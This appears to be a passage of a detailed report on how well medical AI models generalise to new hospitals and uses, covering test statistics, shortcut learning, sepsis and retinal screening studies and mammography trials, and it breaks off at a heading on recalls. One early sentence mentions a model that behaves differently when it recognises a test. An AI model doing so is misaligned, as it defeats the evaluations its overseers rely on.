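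Relying on a shortcut such as the portable X-ray machine is a different fault. A shortcut can be the best available strategy on the training data, and then every copy would tend to learn it. With the new camera, however, some copies did well and others did worse, and the original test gave no basis for choosing between them.

Language models that score alike on one test can also differ on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, then made 20 versions of each by training it further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. All the versions' judgments agreed well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. Their associations of jobs with men or women matched US employment statistics much less consistently, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

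An external validation applies to the exact version that the company tested. If the company retrains the model and gets the same score at its own hospital, it can't assume that the old results from other hospitals still hold. It can check with little effort by retraining the model several times and comparing the copies' outputs on unfamiliar data. Different outputs are a clear warning, but matching outputs are only weak evidence that the old results hold, since all the copies may share a fault. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is an extreme case, because no score from a test it recognizes could distinguish it from a well-behaved model.

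### What a test without failures can show

The most serious failures are often rare, so a developer may run a large test and see none. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a rule, which they credit to Hanley, for this situation. If nothing goes wrong in n cases, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%.

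The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each trial fails with probability p. This chance falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n, as long as n is above about 30.

A failure rate of 0.1% may be fine for a tool whose output a radiologist checks. It would allow up to 100 failures a month in the chest-pain app, at 100,000 conversations a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need three million trials without a failure.

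The independence of the trials matters as much as their number. If reviewers found no dangerous advice in RecovryAI's 43,200 conversations, applying the rule to conversations would give a limit of 0.007%. But if an error depends mostly on the patient, such as on an accent or an unusual complication, the company has closer to 525 independent trials than 43,200, and the limit is about 0.6% of patients. Similarly, if errors depend mostly on the question, a tester who runs 30 questions 100 times each has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000.

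The same algebra applies to hospitals. If software passes at all five hospitals that test it, the share of hospitals where it would fail could still be as high as 45%. If it passes at all three of three hospitals, the limit is 63%. To bring the limit below 5%, the company would need the software to pass at 59 randomly chosen hospitals without a failure.

The trials also have to match real use. Suppose an app is tested in 3,000 trials, and one kind of message has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each trial but makes up 5% of what users send. Even if the app fails on every such message, there is about a 5% chance that the trials include none and the app passes. Its failure rate in use would be 5%, which is 50 times the limit from the test. The test puts no limit on the failure rate for a kind of message that testers never include.

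### Methods that carry results further

#### Reweighting

If a developer knows how the mix of patients differs at a new site, it can reweight its test results to match that mix. In the example of severe and mild pneumonia, the first hospital's test patients are 80% severe and the clinic's are 20% severe. The developer counts each mild case four times and each severe case as a quarter, and gets the clinic's 75% sensitivity without labelling any of the clinic's X-rays. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes guarantees for models trained with similar weights, if the link between input and label is the same in both places.

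Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the first hospital tested 100 pneumonia patients, the reweighted result is about as precise as an unweighted result from 31, because it depends mostly on the 20 mild cases. If the test had no mild cases, reweighting could not make up for their absence. The company also has to know that severity is the difference that matters, because weighting for severity does not correct for a new type of scanner.

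#### The trend between familiar and new data

Experiments also offer encouraging evidence that accuracy on familiar data can predict accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks and compared each model's accuracy on the two kinds of data. On a suitably stretched scale, the results often fell close to a straight line. Accuracy on familiar data explained 99% or more of the variation in accuracy on several new collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles, 98% for satellite images from later years, and 88% for wildlife photographs from new cameras. Accuracy was often lower on the new data, but it fell by a predictable amount, and models that did better on familiar data usually did better on new data.

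*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to use this accuracy trend without labels. How often two models give the same answer also tends to follow a line, and when both trends are strong, the two lines nearly coincide. A developer can then estimate accuracy at a new hospital by counting how often models agree on its unlabelled images. In those experiments, when the accuracy trend was weak, the agreement trend was weak too, so a weak agreement trend is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. The pattern is empirical, with no general proof, and was tested on eight datasets.

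In Miller and colleagues' only hospital example, accuracy on familiar hospitals did not reliably predict accuracy on a new one. They trained models to find tumors in images of lymph-node tissue and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift in the images largely to differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue. More recently, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) found that pathology foundation models systematically lost accuracy when the test images no longer resembled the training images.

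Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the usual trend can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data have lower accuracy on data from other sources. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many features irrelevant to the task. Medical data often meet both conditions, since radiologists disagree and hospital images contain much irrelevant detail.

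A positive trend across a whole dataset can also hide a negative one in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.86. They then searched for groups of images where the trend reversed, and found a group of 55,000, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions such as disease of the membrane around the lungs.

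A trend can reverse in most of the data and still look strong overall. Suppose just over three-quarters of patients belong to one group. Model A is right for 80% of that group and 60% of the other patients, while model B is right for 78% and 80%. Model B is more accurate overall, by about 78% to 75%, although it is less accurate in the larger group.

A search through 71,433 images could find a reversed trend by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and checked the trend with others. Random groups of images kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so the chosen images were not simply hard cases. The finding doesn't show that the reversal is common at every hospital. In a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the researchers found it in only a small share of the images.

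Methods that predict accuracy without labels have a related weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many of them and found that they failed on data where subgroups carried strong misleading associations, which is where a hospital would most want a warning.

#### Declining to answer

A model can also be more reliable if it declines to classify some inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first substantial guarantees for learning when the new data may differ from the training data in any way, even if an adversary chose them. The algorithm may decline to classify an input, but it must classify nearly all inputs like those in its training data, and the share of new inputs that it misclassifies must be small.

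Their algorithm uses the disagreement behind underspecification. It trains an ordinary model, then looks for another that agrees with the first on the training data but often disagrees with it on the new inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such models. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a variant of the algorithm on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. Most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

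The guarantee limits errors but not how often the algorithm abstains on new data. Goldwasser and colleagues mention lung scans from before 2019, which contain no covid-19. An algorithm trained on them might have to reject many scans from 2020. The rejection rate at a new hospital is at most the rate at the original hospital plus a measure of how much the two sets of inputs differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With a 2% rejection rate at the original hospital and a difference of 0.6, the algorithm could reject up to 62% of X-rays at the new one. If it rejected that many and made errors on 1% of all X-rays, it would be wrong on 2.6% of those it answered. Rejections may also fall mostly on one group of patients, and the researchers warn against using the method when that would be harmful.

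They also assume that the correct label for an input never changes and that the algorithm has a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new source. A hospital can supply these inputs, and a chatbot company has them after launch. But if radiologists at the new hospital define pneumonia differently, the correct labels change and the guarantee no longer applies.

Three papers from May 2026 extend this work. Klivans and colleagues compared algorithms that reject single inputs with cruder ones that may reject a hospital's data as a whole. They proved that, without assumptions about the training data, an efficient algorithm of either kind yields an efficient algorithm of the other. Rejecting single inputs was already thought to be intractable even for simple weighted sums, so rejecting a hospital's data as a whole must be as well. But they also found an efficient algorithm for weighted sums when the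 algorithm can obtain the labels of inputs it chooses.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found much faster algorithms for several kinds of rules, provided the training data follow a simple mathematical pattern such as a bell curve, which X-rays do not. Their guarantee also depends on the same λ as Ben-David and colleagues' limit, and it weakens quickly when labels are imperfect. If the algorithm may reject 5% of familiar inputs, the guarantee multiplies certain training errors by 20. When the compromise model and the best model for the training data each get 1% of that data wrong, the guarantee allows an error of 40% on new inputs. An error of 1% would be a good result for chest X-rays, given how often radiologists disagree.

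*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to systems that take a sequence of actions, letting them stop when their situation no longer resembles their training. It argues that any guarantee against arbitrary shifts must either assume some structure or "give up on committing to an action everywhere". This matters for AI agents, but stopping partway through a task isn't always safe. For example, an agent that cancels one prescription and stops before ordering its replacement leaves the patient worse off.

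### The assumption behind each inference

Each of these methods allows a conclusion about untested data only if a further assumption holds. The right-hand column lists the main difficulty in applying each method to a general-purpose model.

| Basis for the conclusion | What has to be true | Difficulty for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Random test at one source | New cases come from the same source | Users find new uses after launch |
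| Correction for prevalence | Sick patients look the same everywhere, and so do healthy ones | Most requests involve no single condition to count |
| Reweighting | Each kind of input has the same right answer in both places, and the test included every kind | Nobody can list every kind of input |
| Interval for the next site | The next site resembles a random draw from the same group | No list of tasks exists to draw from |
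| Ben-David and colleagues' limit | One model could do well in both places | Many requests have no single right answer |
| Rule of three | Trials are independent and match real use, and testers recognize failures | The mix of real requests is unknown before launch |
| Trend between familiar and new data | New data differ in ways that preserved the trend before | A good average can hide a reversed trend in one use |
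| Abstention | The right answer for each input stays the same, and new inputs are available | The proofs mostly cover yes-or-no labels |

External validation in medicine relies mainly on the assumption that the next hospital is comparable to those already tested, which is what justifies a prediction interval for performance there. Developers can make that assumption more believable by testing at more hospitals and choosing them less selectively, including when the product is a narrow one built on a general-purpose model. If a company tests such a product's reading of X-ray reports at 50 hospitals, it can give the fifty-first a useful estimate of how well the product will perform there. But those results don't show how much the underlying model's performance varies between tasks, so they can't provide an interval for its performance on the next task.

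## Studies of diagnostic models at new hospitals

Many research teams have taken a finished model to hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 such studies from 2015 to early 2021, covering 86 deep-learning models that diagnose from medical images. Seventy of the models (81%) did worse on the outside data than on data from their original source, though often only slightly. Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the breakdown by AUC:

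| Change in AUC on outside data | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 24% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 24% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 47% |
| Rose by 0.05 or more | 5% |

About half the models kept most of their ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, and about a quarter lost much of it. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital can't predict from a study's design which group a model will fall into.

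These figures may be too favorable, because developers have less reason to publish embarrassing results and some of the outside datasets were easy. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, mentions a public collection of breast ultrasounds with very straightforward examples. The outside datasets were also usually smaller than the original ones, so individual results are noisy. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model does better on outside data, because the data may be unrepresentative or may have leaked into training.

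Later reviews of single diseases found smaller gaps. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022), pooled sensitivity was 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones, and specificity was similar in both. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), on age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, found almost no difference in sensitivity between studies with external validation (91%) and those without (90%). But these reviews compare different models, so they can't show how much any one model's performance fell at a new hospital.

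### Models that recognize the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) is a clear early account of why diagnostic software performs worse at new hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

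| Training data | AUC on held-out patients from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Not applicable | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were both in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the significance test could easily have missed a real drop.

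The network trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three, 0.931, but this overstates how well it read X-rays. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1% of the NIH's. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from was useless in Indiana, so the network's score fell to about its level within Mount Sinai, even though it had not become worse at reading X-rays.

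Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on a small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but it could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image alone. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error. The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the ward patients, so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia even within one hospital.

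An experiment showed that the difference in pneumonia rates inflated the scores. The researchers drew several sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the researchers set the rate at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the internal rise because there were only 39 cases there.

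Some of the original difference between the hospitals probably came from how their X-rays were labelled. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays marked pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

### Why a second dataset can hide a shortcut

Researchers call a network's reliance on such cues shortcut learning. Training reinforces the use of any cue that correlates with the diagnosis, and a marker in the corner of an image may be easier to detect than a shadow on the lung.

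Early in the pandemic, many teams built covid-19 detectors quickly by taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, and a model could use it as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published 2021), using 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

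The model did well on held-out images from those sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. A model trained on the Valencia images also did badly elsewhere, although its positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original model still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 on the X-ray, so mismatched labels are an unlikely explanation.

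DeGrave and colleagues also edited images to find out what the model was using. When they put the left-right marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the model's estimate of the odds of covid-19 rose more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the estimate, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

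*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, suggests that better data collection can remove some of these cues. It describes networks that detect specific shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness and contrast. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts that the networks weren't designed to detect.

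DeGrave and colleagues' most important finding for external validation is that shortcuts contributed to the half of the model's performance that remained on the Spanish data. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images there much as it had in the training data, so the model could keep using it. They concluded that only a minority of the model's performance came from signs of disease. The drop in performance on the external test therefore revealed only some of the model's shortcuts.

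Some shortcuts would go undetected no matter how many hospitals tested the software. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Suppose a company's software only flags chest tubes, which appear in 70% of X-rays labelled pneumothorax and 5% of the others. It would have 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity at the first hospital, and about the same at every other hospital that treats the condition in the usual way. But it would miss the patients it is meant to identify, whose collapsed lungs nobody has found yet.

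The company could discover this by reporting sensitivity separately for patients without a tube. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, researchers used the same idea when they matched hip-fracture patients on scanner and urgency. This approach works only for cues that somebody has thought of. Heat maps that highlight the influential parts of an image can help people find others, although Zech and colleagues consider such methods inexact.

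### Sepsis alerts already in use

Hospitals sometimes adopt a model before any outsider has tested it. The Epic Sepsis Model, built into a widely used electronic patient record system, estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it, although it had not gone through FDA review. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

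University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, and about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

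Only part of the gap was a failure to generalize. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so this input, like the chest tube, can improve a model's score without giving the doctor new information.

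Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published external AUCs for this version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it did better at every site. This is good evidence that the update helped. However, all four systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study didn't test an untouched model at a new hospital. Wong and colleagues say they can't tell how it performs without tuning.

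Even after tuning, sites needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. The threshold for catching 60% of cases was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

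Two features of the study may make the model look better than it is. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, since the model can't score them reliably, and at Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, so some alerts may have been counted as correct only because doctors responded to them. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

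### Retinal screening, where performance often held

Software that looks for diabetic retinopathy has a better record, although the first large comparison was discouraging. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven systems from five of the 23 companies invited to take part. All seven ran on 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, none of which the companies had used in development. Measured against the original graders' readings, the systems had sensitivities from 51% to 86% and specificities from 60% to 84%.

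Those graders made mistakes too, so experts regraded the images from 735 visits without seeing the earlier verdicts. Against this better standard, the human graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%, and one system did about as well on both. Two others caught 93% of cases but raised more false alarms. The most worrying system found only 74% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, while the human graders found all of them in images clear enough to grade.

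All seven systems had regulatory approval somewhere or were in clinical use. The study shows that products with the same purpose can perform very differently on the same patients. It doesn't show how much each system's performance had dropped from its internal results. Lee and colleagues had agreed not to reveal which company made which system.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), a larger British study, named the products it tested. It ran eight systems on 1.2 million images from the screening program in North East London, which had supplied no training data. Three of the companies had also taken part in the American study. The systems detected 96% to 99.5% of proliferative cases and 84% to 99% of all cases that should be referred to a specialist under English rules. These figures aren't directly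 comparable with the American ones, because the veterans' program counted even mild retinopathy as a reason for referral and the English program generally does not. The result for severe disease is still reassuring, and it was largely consistent across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation.

The systems differed much more in their false-alarm rates, which sensitivity does not measure. Among patients with no visible retinopathy, the best system flagged 4% and the worst 61%. In the London researchers' plan, a human grader would check every flagged patient, so the worst system would be safe but would save little work. For some systems, the false-alarm rate varied by up to 44 percentage points between groups of patients.

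Other large tests were also encouraging. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 primary care clinics. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026), a review, reports that the system had 91% sensitivity and 91% specificity in that study. Most of the researchers worked for EyeArt's maker, but including every consecutive visit left them little room to choose easy patients. The same review reports 91% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a Google system in Thailand. Google's first published model had exceeded 96% sensitivity and 93% specificity on two independent datasets in 2016, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026), so the loss in Thailand, if there was one, was modest. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis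 and Management* (2025) reports 83% sensitivity and 93% specificity for a system tested on 47,000 patients at multiple sites in China.

Retinal screening models may perform well at new hospitals because so much of the screening is standardized. Programs photograph the same parts of the eye, and graders use internationally recognized scales. Sepsis isn't diagnosed from a standard image, and hospitals don't agree on when it starts. If this explanation is right, how much a model's performance drops at a new hospital depends more on how similar the task is there than on how advanced the model is.

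### Broad pretraining in pathology and radiology

The models described so far learned mainly from labelled examples of the task. Developers now often start from a foundation model already trained on a huge collection of images, which should include more stains, scanners and patients than any one hospital could supply. The most direct evidence on whether this helps comes from pathology.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten such models on 2,000 small tissue images of five types of cancer from five medical centers. For each image, they found the 50 others that a model treated as most similar. They counted how many showed the same cancer and how many came from the same center, and divided the first total by the second to get a robustness index. If 30 of the 50 shared the cancer type and 40 shared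 the center, the index would be 0.75.

Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the output of another model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical center 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. In mistakes between breast and colon cancer, more than 95% of the closest misleading images came from the same center as the misclassified image, compared with 20% expected by chance. Phikon-v2 was also less robust than the original Phikon.

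Later studies found progress, but no model free of the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes work by Kömen and colleagues, in which 20 models scored from 0.46 to 0.88 on a version of the index where 1 is full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Correcting for stain and for center reduced the losses across hospitals but did not eliminate them. The twelve-model comparison in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* found that foundation models were consistently more robust than older networks and generalized better to dissimilar images. Size helped only up to a point, with mid-sized models matching or outperforming larger ones.

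*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three datasets and got nearly the same order each time, so a model that resists differences between centers in one dataset will probably do so in another. Developers can also make a model less sensitive to such differences after pretraining. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes extra training that teaches a model to ignore differences in stain and scanner. It raised the index of every model tested by 0.05 to 0.37 and brought most close to 0.9, with only a small loss of information about the tissue. The benchmark behind those figures covers 34 medical centers, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

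Broad pretraining has therefore probably narrowed the drop in pathology, but it doesn't remove the cause. A model that learns from unlabelled images records both the shape of a cell and the shade of the dye, because both are regular features of the images and no label marks only the shape as relevant. The index is also an indirect measure, because it describes how a model arranges images, not how accurate a diagnostic tool built on the model will be at a new hospital.

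The older radiology studies give a partial answer. Zech's and DeGrave's teams both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and both found that the networks still relied on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also tried a network with no pretraining, and it generalized no better. These results are weak evidence about models pretrained on millions of X-rays, because everyday photographs teach a network little about how hospitals differ. The pathology results suggest that such models would do better than the older ones but could still identify which hospital an image came from.

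### What tests on stored records leave out

Nearly all these studies ran software on records from patients whose care was already over. Only three of the 83 studies that Yu and colleagues reviewed collected any data prospectively. Using past records makes large samples practical, but it can't show what doctors would have done with the output. The Michigan researchers came closest to showing this. They found that the first Epic model identified 183 sepsis patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. These patients had the most to gain from an alert, but nobody knows how many of the 183 alerts doctors would have acted on, or whether the patients would have done better. The study of the second version covered the model in live use, but it was not designed to measure deaths either.

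The hospitals and products in these studies were also not chosen at random. Ninety-five percent of the veterans in Lee and colleagues' study were men. Only five of 23 companies took part in that study and eight of 25 in the London one, and a company that expected a poor result had good reason to decline. The four health systems that tested the new sepsis model are large organizations with their own researchers. Even if they were typical, their results vary so much that the AUC at the next health system could be as low as about 0.71, by the simple formula in the previous section. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients.

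Published results also become outdated. The veterans' photographs were taken from 2006 to 2018 with a single model of camera, and companies have since revised their software and clinics have bought new equipment. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still running the first Epic model, so the better figures for its successor don't apply to them. The season may also affect results, and Emory's data on the new model cover only August and September 2024. They leave out winter, when flu and other infections bring in many more patients who look as if they might have sepsis.

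## Trials, recalls and monitoring after authorization

Tests on stored photographs leave out two steps of clinical use. In a working clinic, a nurse first has to take a usable photograph, often while other patients wait, and the patient then has to be able to act on the result. Google's retinopathy software had done very well on stored photographs, but both steps caused problems when clinics in Thailand used it.

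### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the software. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. The threshold protects accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy.

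Accuracy measured only on graded photographs hides this problem, as in the earlier example of pneumonia software that rejected difficult X-rays. Another test on archived photographs might not have revealed it, because archives tend to hold pictures that someone judged good enough to keep. Better conditions for taking the photographs might have helped more than a better network. Beede told NZ Optics that developers should study such technology in the clinic, with clinicians and patients, before deploying it widely.

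The software's accuracy held up well in Thailand. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where the software graded photographs during the visit. It caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, as the previous section noted, while the regional retina specialists who checked every image as a safety measure caught 85%, with almost identical specificity. The sites referred nearly a third of all patients, some for disease and others for ungradable images or poor eyesight. Whether these referrals saved anyone's sight depends on how many of those patients reached an eye clinic and got treatment, and the study had no comparison group without the software.

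### Two large studies of breast screening

Breast screening has much stronger evidence, including MASAI, a randomized trial with more than 100,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish program. The trial assigned women either to that standard or to a system in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

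The results came out in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that after the first 80,033 women, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that among all the women, the detection rate was 29% higher with AI support and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The main result came later because it depended on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram has seemed clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published it in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

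| MASAI result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal. This result established that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most women without a large loss. The AI group also had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers, but the trial did not establish that the software prevents interval cancers.

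Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, but they raise the measured sensitivity just as much. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, and the European panel took them as a sign of real benefit. That seems reasonable, but results from the next round would be better evidence. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior researcher, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure" of deaths from breast cancer, which the trial did not measure directly.

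MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did not improve on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). A clinic that installs version 2.1 is relying on a trial of a different model. The newer version is probably at least as good, but women are assigned a second reader based on the top score, so the update also changes which women get one.

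#### Radiologists who chose when to use the software

The German PRAIM study was larger than MASAI and closer to ordinary use, but had a weaker design. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analyzed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. Vara's software labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist read an examination as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look.

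Radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI viewer, which nearly spoiled the comparison. Many opened it for examinations already tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the difficult ones, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. As a result, the examinations read without AI contained more cancer to begin with. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and give more weight to examinations that could plausibly have been read either with or without AI. After this adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and they called back slightly fewer women for further tests. The result held up in several checks and agrees with MASAI. Still, an adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers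 have recognized, and they learned of this one because radiologists happened to mention it.

The safety net alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts and found 204 cancers as a result. They also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up. Many of the extra cancers detected were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive. Radiologists found 1.4 cases of it per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without.

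These two studies are the best evidence so far that a diagnostic model can help in routine care. Both looked at the use of a model on standardized images in an organized screening program, where radiologists made the final decision. Few AI devices have comparable evidence.

### Recalls

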